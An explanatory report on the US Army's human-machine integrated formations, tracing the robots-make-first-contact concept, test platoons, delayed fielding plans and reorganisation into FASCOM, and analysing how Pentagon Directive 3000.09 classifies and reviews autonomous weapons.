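# The US Army's human-machine integrated formations and the debate over autonomous weapons

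## The concept: robots meet the enemy before soldiers do

A human-machine integrated formation (HMIF) is a US Army combat unit that combines soldiers with ground robots and drones under one commander. The Army calls the wider effort human-machine integration (HMI). The machines should find the enemy and draw the enemy's first shots before any soldier comes within reach. Army Futures Command began promoting such units in 2023 and planned to start with platoons. A platoon usually has a lieutenant and a few dozen soldiers, so trying a new way of fighting with one costs relatively little.

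The Army created Futures Command in 2018 to lead its modernisation. The command decided what new equipment should be able to do, ran experiments and drafted concepts for fighting in the 2030s, while other offices bought the equipment and trained the soldiers. Gen. James Rainey, an infantry officer since 1987 and a former division commander, took over in October 2022. The command then had more than 17,000 soldiers and civilians, according to *Strategic Landpower Dialogue* (2024), a public interview with Rainey at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In October 2025 the Army merged Futures Command into a new command, whose concepts branch became the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (FASCOM) a year later. Rainey's promises from 2023 to 2025 are therefore not necessarily the policy of the successor organisations.

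Part of the reasoning came from watching the war in Ukraine. In Breaking Defense's *Looking through the ‘front windshield’* (2023), Rainey predicted that American units would fight under constant observation. He thought attacking was bringing heavier losses but was still how armies won. An army attacking defenders who can see it coming will lose soldiers when the two sides meet, and HMI is meant to have robots make that contact first.

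### First contact

First contact is the moment a unit and its enemy first detect or fire on each other. In a summer 2023 speech that Army Times reported, Rainey used a river crossing to explain the problem. An attacker has to send soldiers across in the open, on boats or an assault bridge. If the enemy has dug in on the far bank and kept quiet, the attackers learn where its machine guns are only when the guns open fire and kill soldiers who are crossing.

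A machine could get the same information. A drone over the far bank may spot the guns, and if it misses them, an unmanned vehicle that goes onto the bridge first may lead the gunners to fire and reveal their position. Rainey applied the same reasoning to ambushes and to minefields, where first contact is an explosion under whoever is in front.

Rainey also told Breaking Defense that units would be in "constant contact of some form", including electronic contact. An enemy may pick up a platoon's radio signals hours before anyone shoots, and radio-controlled robots add more signals. The idea of sending robots first therefore works best for the first *dangerous* contact (the first shot, the first mine), and anyone counting successes has to settle that definition beforehand.

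### Drones, then armed robots, then troops

Capt. Tim Young, who commanded the Army's experimental company at Fort Moore, Georgia, laid out the scheme at a demonstration in October 2023. U.S. Army's *Fort Moore hosts Human Machine Integration Summit* (2023) quotes his description of sensor drones in front, armed robots behind them, and troops who come in last "to finish the fight". A later article by Young and a co-author, Young and Winstead (2025), in *Human-Machine Integration*, gives the working parts:

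1. Drones go out first, while their operators stay behind the troops' own front line. One team flies reconnaissance along the routes and over places where the enemy may be. Another can attack what the first team finds, with a drone that drops small guided bombs or with a loitering munition, a flying warhead that circles before it dives on a target.
2. Ground robots follow, still ahead of every soldier. The main type, called ORIGIN, is a converted cargo carrier with a remotely operated machine gun on top. Unarmed four-legged robots look into buildings and hidden ground. The armed robots draw the enemy's fire and shoot back, continuously, to keep the defenders' heads down.
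3. Soldiers assault last, against an enemy whose positions they now know.

The hard part for the commander is spacing the robots and the riflemen. If the riflemen open fire too soon, as they often did in the company's experiments, they make first contact themselves and the robots do not protect them.

### Where the slogan came from

The idea predates Rainey's command. In 2016 Bob Sadowski, chief roboticist at the Army's tank research centre, called for a "robotic vanguard" and saw no reason for a crewed vehicle to meet the enemy first. He wanted the robot to be the "bullet catcher", according to the U.S. Army's *Robots* (2016).

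The wording about blood seems to be Rainey's. "We should never again trade blood for first contact," he told soldiers at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in the summer of 2023, and that August he said the Army should trade robots instead. Christine Wormuth, then Secretary of the Army (its civilian head), announced the HMIF initiative on 9 October. Her goal, as published in *Secretary of the Army Opening Remarks at AUSA 2023* (Mejia, 2023), was "always having robots, not soldiers, make first contact", and she did not mention blood. A year later, *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (Lacdan, 2024), an Army News Service article, attributed the goal of "no blood for first contact" to her. Crediting her with the goal is reasonable because she had made it official, but Rainey had been using the phrase for months before her speech.

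He changed the wording of this promise over time. In December 2023 he spoke of a "moral responsibility" not to trade blood, as Thompson (2023) reported in *Rainey*. In June 2024 he conceded to his CSIS audience that the enemy "will get lucky once in a while". By March 2025, in Defense One's *The Army wants AI to take physical risk off of its soldiers* (2025), the phrase had become "no blood *through* first contact". Read literally, this promises more because it covers the whole opening clash, though he may have meant nothing by the change. The June 2024 version is the sensible standard for judging the Army, because a screen of drones will not find every mine.

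### What the Army claims, and how one could check

The claim that robots save lives is the easiest to test. The reasoning is that a wrecked robot costs only money. One could count how often the enemy's first shot or mine hits a machine rather than a person. Wormuth said "always," so the target is 100 percent. One could also run the same mock battle many times, with and without the robots, against opponents free to fight as they like, and compare the casualties. The comparison has to cover the whole battle, because robots at the river bank may save the leading soldiers but also warn the defenders of an assault, which would delay some deaths rather than prevent them. An enemy who has worked out how the unit fights will also look for the operators.

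The concept also reserves for people the work that only they can do. For Wormuth, that meant making "values-based decisions", accepting risk and practising the art of command. Rainey added curiosity and instinct. Machines should take over the danger and whatever else does not need a human. Lt. Gen. Ross Coffman, Rainey's deputy, was openly unsure whether robots would help soldiers or soldiers would help robots. Sometimes he thought a robot's purpose was to get the soldier into a good position, and sometimes he saw the soldier as a dog handler, who brings the robot to the place where it can do what only it can do.

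The obvious measure here is how many soldiers the robots tie up, and so far they tie up too many. AUSA (2024), the newsletter of the Association of the United States Army, reported that Coffman said in March 2024 that two people were operating each robot and that the Army had to get to twelve robots per person, a 24-fold increase. Seven months later, Lacdan still found two soldiers to one robot in some cases. At that ratio, a robot takes soldiers away from work that only humans can do, even if it makes them safer.

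Rainey insisted that machines would not replace soldiers. In an August 2023 speech, he called swapping a tank for a robot "misguided", according to AFCEA's *Gen. James Rainey*. At CSIS he also dismissed as a myth the idea that HMI would allow a smaller military, because somebody has to maintain the robots and soldiers would move from rifle platoons to support units, though he thought individual formations could get smaller. His claim about the military's overall size is more a promise than a finding, but a headcount that includes the mechanics would show whether the Army keeps it. Brig. Gen. Geoffrey Norman, who ran the Army's combat vehicle modernisation team, wanted units to "fight bigger than themselves" without many more crewed vehicles or troops, according to AFCEA's *Army of Robots*. If that works, someone will be tempted to save money by cutting troops, and Rainey will not be the one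 who decides.

The point about mechanics is also in some tension with his claim, reported by Defense One, that the right mix of humans and machines could make heavy units lighter and easier to sustain. That may be true if robots let the Army deploy with less armour. Measuring fuel, spare parts and repair hours per unit would settle the question.

The weakest claim is that the technology is ready. "All this can be done today," Rainey said in August 2023. Lt. Gen. Robert Rasch, whose office had to assemble the equipment, was more cautious. He told Army Times that driving off-road without a human was "still hard" and needed expensive sensors, and he expected fully developed programmes most likely between 2035 and 2040. Norman said that poor reliability and ruggedness were obstacles to soldiers adopting the robots. His research suggested that robots suited surveillance and defence but might not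 be able to attack for now, which is a problem for a concept whose standard example is an assault across a river.

Rainey himself complained about demonstrations in which one truck follows another around a parking lot and runs over the curb, Breaking Defense reported. He wanted to stop waiting for the robot tank and use what already worked. So "today" probably refers to drones, remote controls and gun mounts, not vehicles that can drive themselves through mud. If so, he was roughly right about the parts. Whether they make a working platoon depends on measures like the hours between breakdowns and the distance at which an operator keeps control. In March 2025 the Army was aiming to field its first such platoons by 2027, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

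### Driving is not firing

In this debate, "autonomy" can refer to movement, meaning a vehicle's ability to drive or fly itself, or to engagement, meaning a weapon's ability to select and attack targets without a further human decision. A machine can have either kind without the other.

In his 2016 talk, Sadowski cited a convoy of seven driverless vehicles that the Army had run in 2014 at more than 40 miles an hour. He pointed out that replacing 16 drivers with software also removes the 16 rifles that protected the convoy, and suggested arming the trucks, with a soldier as "remote triggerman". Such a truck would drive itself but never fire by itself. The reverse is true of a fixed gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, which selects its own targets but does not move.

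Army writers do not always separate independent driving from independent shooting. In *What is HMI?*, Maj. Andrew Storey, a force-development officer, sorts HMI into four stages by how independent the machine is. His third stage, augmentation, puts choosing a route and attacking a target on the same scale, as if better driving led naturally to independent shooting, though it doesn't have to.

People usually describe the decision to fire as part of a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. The loop might begin when an armed robot's camera picks up a man with a rifle on the far bank of a river.

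- With a human *in the loop*, the robot cannot fire until a soldier decides to attack that man.
- With a human *on the loop*, the robot goes ahead unless a supervising soldier stops it in time.
- With the human *out of the loop*, the robot selects and attacks the man without anyone supervising the attack.

These are conventions, and people use them loosely. Storey defines "in the loop" as "appropriate human judgment" before an attack, which need not mean that a human approves every shot. His definition is close to the wording of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. He also says the insistence on a human in the loop is the current limit on what augmentation can achieve.

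### Who decides to fire

In the first experimental platoon, Young and Winstead write, every armed ground robot had a human gunner, so a soldier was in the loop. The speeches were vaguer. Rainey said that the Army would never hand "ethical decision-making in combat" to a robot and that no computer would ever do tactical decision-making. He didn't say that a soldier would decide on each shot, though most listeners would take him to mean that. A captain who orders robots to clear the far bank has already made an ethical and a tactical decision, and Rainey's statement leaves open whether the robots then need permission for every burst. Rasch's phrase, "humans in that decision cycle", leaves this open too.

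Other officers were more open to autonomy. In March 2023 Lt. Gen. Scott McKean, who ran Futures Command's concepts centre, asked whether the Army would one day employ autonomous systems autonomously. "The answer could be yes," he said, depending on the role, the place and the purpose. Coffman, on the same panel, did not want "the machine deciding what it does". In the account by AUSA (2023), neither man was talking specifically about firing weapons.

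In 2021 Gen. Mike Murray, Rainey's predecessor, asked whether a human could make 100 separate engagement decisions against a swarm of 100 drones, and whether a human in the loop was necessary when the target was itself a machine (AUSA's *Race for Speed is A New Army Priority*). His second question concerned only machine targets, but the defenders on a river bank are mostly people.

Coffman's ratio of twelve robots to one person also raises Murray's problem. One soldier can make the decisions for one gun, but if several of twelve robots come under fire at once, that soldier has to keep some of them waiting, approve shots at a glance, or let the machines decide. Radio links also fail, and although Rainey stressed protecting the connection between soldier and robot, no officer explained in these speeches what an armed robot should do once it loses contact with its operator.

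Rainey evidently regarded part of this as unsettled, because he asked students at the Army War College which functions would likely stay human, aided by machines, between 2030 and 2040. *Beyond DOTMLPF-P* (Frazier, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) included a "playbook" in its answer and illustrated the idea with a quotation from an executive at the defence contractor Collins Aerospace. The human calls a play, as a quarterback does, and the machines carry it out. The machines might well choose the targets, even though a soldier would still give the order.

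## The test platoons and what became of the fielding plan

Futures Command tested the concept with two experimental platoons, which Rainey announced in 2023. One belonged to the light infantry at Fort Moore and the other to the opposing force, the resident troops who play the enemy when other units come to the Army's National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California.

### Light infantry and tanks

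The infantry platoon's main demonstration was an attack on a building across open ground, with 20 soldiers and four robotic vehicles. Robots with smoke generators hid the approach, Military Times reported from a talk by Rainey. Other robots carried tethered drones that jammed the enemy's signals and extended the soldiers' own network. Small drones placed camera robots on the rooftops, and even smaller drones flew in through the windows and sent back a plan of the rooms. Robot "dogs" then searched inside for hazards and enemy troops.

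The Fort Irwin platoon had to work with armoured units, but its robots could not keep up with them, so Rainey started it on defensive positions. He imagined giving a company of 14 tanks four robots, ten more soldiers and a couple of armoured carriers, which could launch loitering munitions or bring up ammunition and batteries. He was particularly interested in evacuating the wounded. Carrying one stretcher takes four soldiers, so a robot with four stretchers and a medic on board would free sixteen. That would be useful even if the tanks still met the enemy first. Very little seems to have been published since about how this platoon performed, so the evidence is mostly about the infantry.

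### Eighteen soldiers and three armed robots

The experimental company at Fort Moore published its own account of its robot platoon. Young and Winstead give it 18 soldiers, all of them infantrymen:

| Part of the platoon | Soldiers | Main machines |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 4 | Two light trucks for the leaders |
| Air section | 5 | A reconnaissance drone, a bomb-dropping drone, loitering munitions |
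| Ground section | 9 | Three armed ORIGIN robots, two robot dogs, two small reconnaissance drones |

Each ORIGIN needed two soldiers, an operator and a gunner, the ratio Coffman complained about. The company built the platoon from the people and equipment it could get, and had not established through testing that eighteen was the best number. The article calls the result the smallest structure thought to be effective.

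With the manufacturers' representatives on hand, soldiers became proficient with the machines in a week and could fix faults themselves after about two weeks. The platoon then fought exercises against opponents who were free to act as they liked, and went on to Fort Irwin, where it joined a cavalry squadron and a parachute battalion in fighting the resident opposing force.

Young and Winstead report "tremendous success" for the air section, which destroyed whole platoons and armoured vehicles in the exercise before any soldier fired. The ground robots drew fire away from soldiers. Both results are what the concept was meant to achieve, but the article gives no numbers for either, and Young commanded the company. Young and Winstead praise the drones more strongly, which suggests that a platoon with good drones and no ground robots might have done nearly as well, though no published trial compares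 such a platoon with one that has both.

Most of the faults Young describes concern the ground robots. They could not go far from their operators unless a drone overhead relayed the signal, and the company wanted an extra drone for that purpose. An ORIGIN could not drive with its camera mast up or its cabled drone in the air, so the dog handlers had to fly small drones to see what lay behind cover. Batteries needed constant planning, and radios, drones and robots could jam one another. The Army also had not settled its rules for using armed drones at such low levels of command.

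### Project Convergence, March 2024

The Fort Irwin exercises were part of Project Convergence, a large Army experiment with more than 240 pieces of technology, some from allied forces. In the main demonstration, described by Defense News, an infantry company attacked a desert village. The company hid in the surrounding mountains while scout drones surveyed the village. An eight-rotor drone dropped three mortar rounds on a roof and left small rolling camera robots on the ground. Ground robots with machine guns then fired on the enemy's positions while the troops moved in.

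Two failures from the same event are more informative. In one, a robot launched a line charge, a rope of explosive that clears a lane through a minefield, and the charge did not go off as intended. Rainey included minefields among his examples of what robots should face first. If the charge fails in a real attack, someone has to decide whether to send another robot or a soldier.

In the other, the Army jammed itself, and a friendly drone swarm fell out of the sky. Engineers quickly fixed the problem by switching on a function that manages how the Wi-Fi routes traffic. But the fault comes with the concept, because putting more machines in front of the soldiers means more radios competing for the same frequencies, even before the enemy jams anything.

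Alexander Miller, technology adviser to the Army's chief of staff, wanted robots that did not take "a single rifleman off" the line to control them. The platoon he had just watched fell far short of that goal. Benjamin Jensen, who studies wargaming at CSIS, was optimistic about the idea but expected it to take longer than the Army thought, because armies often need years to build new kinds of units outside a major war.

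### No published casualty figures

Neither the Army nor the reporters who watched its exercises have published a count of casualties with and without the robots. There are also no public figures for how often operators lost control of a machine, or how often a machine rather than a soldier made first contact. The claim that robots save lives is therefore plausible but not yet backed by public measurements.

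The Army probably has some of the numbers. *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025), a set of slides from an Army weapons laboratory, lists "quantitative performance metrics" among the data from mock battles and live firing in 2023 and 2024. The laboratory also measured crews' workload in three seating arrangements, but the slides include neither the metrics nor the workload results.

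The soldiers liked joysticks and game-console controls, and doubted that voice commands would work in the chaos of battle. They wanted a kill switch, and control over lethal force as long as it was not burdensome. One piece of advice to the designers was "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me". They mostly expected a company or higher headquarters to hold autonomous weapons and lend them to platoons when needed, which differs somewhat from having a permanent robot platoon. An armed robot that works far from its gunner needs override functions and displays for aiming when the video arrives late, but research on both was still only planned in March 2025.

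### One controller and a link that holds

Every type of machine came with its own control unit, so a platoon with six types might carry six. Rasch wanted to reduce them to a few, possibly one. In Breaking Defense's *Army eyeing first Human Machine Integrated Formations in 2027*, officials described two versions of a common controller, a handheld device for infantry on foot and a station in the back of an armoured carrier for tank units. They expected the controller to be unfinished when the first platoons received it.

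AeroVironment's *AV's Tomahawk Awarded $5.1M Contract for Human-Machine Integrated Formations Project* announced in May 2025 that the Army had picked the company's handheld controller for the infantry. In October, the company won a contract to supply a single interface for planning missions and controlling robots and their payloads, according to its *AV Awarded U.S. Army RCCTO Contract for Kinesis*. A common controller saves weight and training time, but it does not by itself let one soldier watch more robots.

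The radio link was the other worry. "We don't want a robot wandering off the battlefield," Rasch told Breaking Defense, and he didn't want an enemy taking one over either. His office was working on backup networks because a robot with only one link is lost when that link fails. *Advancing Military Robotics* (Gonzales, 2024) reported that his office had already invited companies to a meeting on the HMIF network in September 2024. Encryption and backups are sensible answers, but the Army has not published results showing how well the links resisted a competent jammer or hacker.

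### The fielding date moves to 2027

The early deadlines were very short. In October 2023 Rainey's goal was to have existing robots in platoons by the end of the fiscal year, meaning September 2024, according to the U.S. Army report on the Fort Moore summit. Defense Daily's *AFC Head Details Army’s ‘Major Effort’ To Experiment With Human-Machine Integration* has him aiming for full prototype platoons by early 2025, for further experiments. The Army first asked Congress for HMIF money in its fiscal 2025 budget, a modest $33 million. By March 2025 the target for fielding was 2027, and the plan had three overlapping stages:

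- **Fiscal 2024 to 2027:** soldiers steer the ground robots remotely from fairly close by. The main jobs are reconnaissance and hiding the unit.
- **Fiscal 2027 to 2029:** the robots get more autonomy, so that fewer soldiers can run them from further away and use them for supporting fire in an attack.
- **Fiscal 2028 to 2030:** the robots take part in attacks and breakthroughs, and carry supplies autonomously.

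The platoons due in 2027 would therefore mostly scout and make smoke. The river assault that Rainey used to explain the idea would come in the last stage, about seven years after he said the technology was ready.

After delays, the Army also dropped its plan to rely on the software it had spent years writing to drive ground robots. Rasch explained in Breaking Defense's *Army negotiating contract for autonomy software for robotic initiative* (2025) that it would buy commercial software instead. He wanted one operator to control four robots, while Coffman's target had been twelve. Soldiers would get two platoons' worth of upgraded robots for an exercise at the National Training Center between October and December 2026.

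No report of that exercise appears to have come out by early December 2026. The Army has not announced that it fielded an HMIF platoon, but it does not seem to have publicly cancelled the plan. The deadline has not passed, so it is too early to call the plan a failure.

The Army seems to have absorbed HMIF into broader work under other names. In February 2026 it opened an office to buy robots and autonomy software, whose top priority is "formation-based" autonomy for light, Stryker and armoured brigades. The office's introductory slides, CPE Mission Autonomy (2026), don't mention HMIF. But they list Lt. Col. Jonathan Judy, who had presented the 2027 plan, as head of a team for resupply and protection, and Rob Monto, who had spoken at the HMIF network meeting, as head of robot control and integration. The fiscal 2026 budget also contained an "Autonomy Formation" effort to speed up robotics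 for armoured and infantry units, according to *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026). Nobody has publicly promised that this work will still produce two platoons in 2027.

### The end of the Robotic Combat Vehicle

The armoured platoon needed a robot that could keep up with tanks. The obvious candidate was the Robotic Combat Vehicle, which was designed as an unmanned combat vehicle rather than converted from a cargo carrier. In September 2023 the Army gave four companies about $24.7 million in total to build two prototypes each (John, 2023, *Army selects four companies for Robotic Combat Vehicle prototypes*). Inside Unmanned Systems reported that the Army expected to decide on production in fiscal 2027 and equip the first unit a year later.

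In March 2025 industry sources heard that Textron's Ripsaw 3 had won the competition. At about the same time, Army leaders put the vehicle on a list of programmes to cut. Congress added $92.5 million to finish the prototypes, but the Army wound the programme down anyway. Brig. Gen. Anthony Gibbs, who runs the new autonomy office, said in Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up* that the vehicle cost too much and that small drones with warheads had made it doubtful that an expensive ground robot would survive. The Army turned to what Gibbs called "trivial mass", large numbers of machines cheap enough to lose.

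This suits Rainey's concept better than the Robotic Combat Vehicle did. A machine whose job is to draw the first shot should be expendable, and a captain with one expensive robot will be tempted to hold it back. The change leaves the armoured platoon worse off, because it lost its most likely candidate for a fast robot.

At a trade show in Detroit, a man who had worked on Army robotics for several years asked Gibbs whether his office was "just another reset". The question was fair, because the Army had started and then stalled many robot programmes. Gibbs pointed to private investment in defence and dual-use technology, which reached $49 billion in 2025, twice the 2023 figure. That is a good reason to expect better machines, but the Army has often had difficulty buying machines in quantity and making them work together.

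### Pickup trucks against minefields

The clearest example of the cheap approach was Project Sandhills 2.0, an obstacle-breaching test at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, from 17 to 28 August 2026. Breaching means opening a lane through mines, wire or ditches, usually under fire. The main vehicle was a Ford F-250 pickup that Forterra had fitted with self-driving equipment. Soldiers drew routes on a screen and sent the trucks out (Allums, 2026, *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today’s Battlefield*).

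Axios' *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"* (2026) reports that one truck placed a line charge, which this time exploded with a blast the reporter could see and feel. Another truck used a turret-mounted 12-gauge shotgun to shoot down two flying targets. Small drones took off one after another from a shipping container, and a company's software searched aerial pictures for mines.

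The shotgun was there because small attack drones could wreck a breaching robot before it reached the obstacle. Roaten had reported this danger in July in *US Army to experiment with C-UAS for autonomous breaching vehicles*. The trucks drove themselves, but the turret was not fully autonomous because a human had to authorise its fire.

Allums, writing for the Army, describes the breaches as successful and mentions no failures. The article omits the number of attempts, the time per lane and the number of mines left behind, and neither account describes an opposing force trying to stop the trucks. Contractors worked beside the soldiers throughout, although Rasch had wanted robots that a unit could run without "a whole bunch of contractors". The test shows that a pickup can deliver the charge, which is progress since 2024, but not whether it can do so under fire.

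### From Futures Command to FASCOM

On 1 October 2025 the Army merged Futures Command, the organisation behind the concept, with its training command to form the Transformation and Training Command. Responsibility for concepts, experiments and requirements went to one of three subordinate commands, the Futures and Concepts Command, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2025 Army Transformation Initiative (ATI) Force Structure and Organizational Proposals* (2026). The Futures and Concepts Command had more than 25,000 people when it held its activation ceremony in February 2026, according to Borgeson's *U.S. Army Futures and Concepts Command activated under T2COM* (2026). Its work covered the whole future Army, and robot platoons were a small part of that.

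On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star command for unmanned and autonomous warfare. The next day, Adam Telle, the acting Army secretary, ordered the creation of FASCOM, which will be the Army's part of Hegseth's command, according to *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command* (Myers, 2026). A three-star general will lead FASCOM, but the Army had not said who when *Three-star will head Army's new autonomy command* (Lawrence, 2026) reported the change on 13 October.

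FASCOM's first task is to develop autonomous units for a corps, a headquarters that directs several divisions. The planned units cover artillery and missiles, supply boats, armoured reconnaissance, breaching, aerial surveillance, and helicopters that work with drones. *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that Telle's memo calls for the equipment for most of these jobs to be bought and fielded by fiscal 2028. The memo also orders planners to fit autonomous systems into at least six existing types of unit: aviation, armour, artillery, supply, engineers and training. Infantry is not on that list, although the first experimental platoon was infantry.

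Infantry will still get robots, but the latest purchases are for carrying things. In August 2026 the Army chose six companies to build machines that bring supplies to the front, extend the network and take casualties back, according to *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations* (John, 2026). Rainey also wanted robots for this work, but it does not involve making first contact with the enemy.

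His idea that robots should take over the most dangerous jobs has survived the reorganisations well, above all among the engineers. So has his habit of starting with what already works, such as a Ford pickup. The Army is also training leaders of units with robots, in a three-week trial course that began in 2026 at Fort Moore, now Fort Benning again, according to the U.S. Army's *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems* (2026). Telle's memo adds drone and robotics specialists to all units that can use them, whereas Young and Winstead had thought that soldiers of any speciality could fill a robot platoon. The part most in doubt is the HMIF itself, a standing platoon in which riflemen attack behind their own armed robots.

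The next serious test of robots at first contact will probably come from the engineers. Breaking Defense's *Army selects four companies for new autonomous breaching program* (2026) reported that the Army picked Caterpillar, Forterra, IDV USA and Overland AI in July 2026 to build breaching prototypes. The machines must clear complex obstacles and minefields under enemy observation and fire, with their operators out of sight. Oliverio says the assessment will take place in early 2027.

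## What Directive 3000.09 requires of an armed robot platoon

The armed robots in the Fort Moore platoon fired only when a soldier fired them. Before the Army can field robots that choose their own targets, it has to satisfy the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the policy in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, signed a new version on 25 January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update, due in early September, but no revised directive seems to have come out by early December, so the Department of Defense's *AUTONOMY IN WEAPON SYSTEMS* (2023) still applies.

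The directive covers only weapons, so unarmed robot dogs, scout drones and supply vehicles fall outside it, however well they drive themselves. How well an armed robot drives itself doesn't affect its classification either, because the definitions depend on who selects the targets. They also don't depend on whether the weapon uses AI. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, quotes an official who expected some autonomous weapons to have no AI.

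### Who selects the target

The glossary defines three classes of weapon:

- A *semi-autonomous weapon* is one meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, choose the moment to fire and guide the munition.
- An *autonomous weapon*, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
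- An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon* is an autonomous weapon with a design that lets an operator step in and stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

A supervised weapon is still an autonomous weapon, so giving a soldier a stop button does not make a robot semi-autonomous.

The directive's glossary defines a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. By the same logic, a soldier could select the four men around one machine gun, but "anyone with a rifle on the far bank" would be a class. The glossary's examples are all aircraft, tanks and ships, so applying the definition to scattered infantry takes some interpretation.

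The definitions also don't quite match, because a weapon counts as autonomous based on what it can do but semi-autonomous based on what someone intends it to do. Noah Tan's Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. The Army could probably treat a robot's gun the same way, by buying one that can choose targets and ruling out that use.

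### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The directive's basic standard is that every weapon it covers must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, has pointed out that the directive has no rule requiring a human in the loop, and the phrase does not appear in the text. Many people nonetheless take the standard to mean that a human must approve each shot. Horowitz also told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", though according to Lawfare, the belief that it bans some weapons is widespread even inside the Pentagon.

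The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that human judgment here means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A captain who sends a robot to the far bank for twenty minutes, knowing what its software can and cannot recognise, may be exercising that judgment even if no soldier approves any burst of fire.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive explains what level of human judgment is "appropriate" or who determines it. The first objection is fair, and the vagueness is deliberate. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons and even between functions of one weapon. The second objection is only partly right, because three named officials decide for weapons that need senior review. For other weapons, the decision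 mostly stays with the service that wants the weapon, which is less reassuring.

The directive also requires a weapon to finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else to break off or get further input from an operator. Its controls must show which actions the soldier performs and which the machine does. Soldiers must be trained in what the software does badly, including when an enemy is trying to fool it.

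### Two approvals, four exemptions and a waiver

An autonomous weapon normally needs senior review twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development. The same officials must approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

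The earlier review mostly covers design and plans. Officials check that the weapon's limits in time and area make sense, that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, they need to see tests under realistic conditions, trained operators, a full legal review, and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways. An approval does not carry over to a version with substantially different algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets. A robot approved for a desert village might need another review before it fought in a city.

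A unit like the Fort Moore platoon could try out an autonomous gun in an exercise without the approvals required for formal development and fielding, although the directive's safety and testing rules would still apply. The glossary defines fielding as operational use, as opposed to tests and exercises, and formal development begins only after a preliminary design review or a comparable milestone. A finished product that the Army bought from a company might need only the fielding review, which matters more now that the Army prefers commercial autonomy software.

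Four kinds of use do not need senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not, "without any modes of operation" in which the Army intends them to work as autonomous weapons.
2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that engage materiel targets, meaning equipment and not people, in "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". They must be protecting an installation with people in it or a platform, such as a vehicle or ship, with people on board.
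3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that engage materiel targets "for defending operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles" or vessels.
4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets, for example some kinds of jamming.

Exempt weapons still have to meet the standard of human judgment, pass tests and a legal review, and go through the ordinary acquisition process. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported in November that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is trying to speed up approvals for weapons that shoot down drones.

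In cases of "urgent military need", the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries may ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgent need or set an expiry date for the waiver. Under a waiver, the Army must still meet the standard of human judgment and the separate testing rules, but the senior officials no longer have to verify that it has.

### A constructed example: one robot in four settings

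Suppose a platoon has a robot vehicle with a machine gun and uses it in four ways. The answers for this hypothetical platoon are an interpretation of the directive's 2023 text, not a Pentagon ruling.

| Setting | Class | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A soldier aims and fires by video | Remotely operated, at most semi-autonomous | No |
| Software proposes targets and the soldier picks each one | Semi-autonomous | No |
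| Software picks and fires inside an area the commander has set, while a soldier can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, before development and before fielding |
| Software shoots down a drone attacking another robot, while a soldier can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, under the exemption for defending unmanned vehicles |

The Fort Moore gunners fired by video. The robot engages only targets a soldier has selected, so even if the gun counts as semi-autonomous, it is exempt from the directive's senior review.

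**Picking from proposed targets** is also exempt, because the glossary allows semi-autonomous weapons to cue "potential targets to operators". The soldier must still decide which target to select, but the definition sets no minimum time for looking at it. A soldier who approves proposals from several robots at a glance may fall short of the judgment standard, but the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous.

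**Firing inside an area** qualifies for no exemption. The commander's boundary helps satisfy the rule about time and area, but drawing it does not select the people inside. The gun is operator-supervised because the soldier can stop it, but the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence against materiel targets, and this robot is attacking people. This setting is the closest to what Rainey's river crossing might become if one soldier had to look after twelve robots.

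**Shooting down the drone** fits the third exemption, because the drone is equipment and the robot under attack is an unmanned vehicle. This exemption is worded more loosely than the one for crewed vehicles, because it omits the words "local defense" and "time-critical". Read literally, it might even cover firing on an enemy armoured vehicle that threatened a robot, although people would be inside.

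The second exemption also leaves out soldiers on foot, because it covers only the defence of installations and crewed platforms. On a literal reading, a robot that automatically shot down drones attacking infantry would need senior review, but one that did so to protect another robot would not. The drafters are unlikely to have intended this, and Pentagon lawyers may find a way around it. The problem did not arise for the shotgun-armed truck at Fort Bragg because a human authorised the turret's fire.

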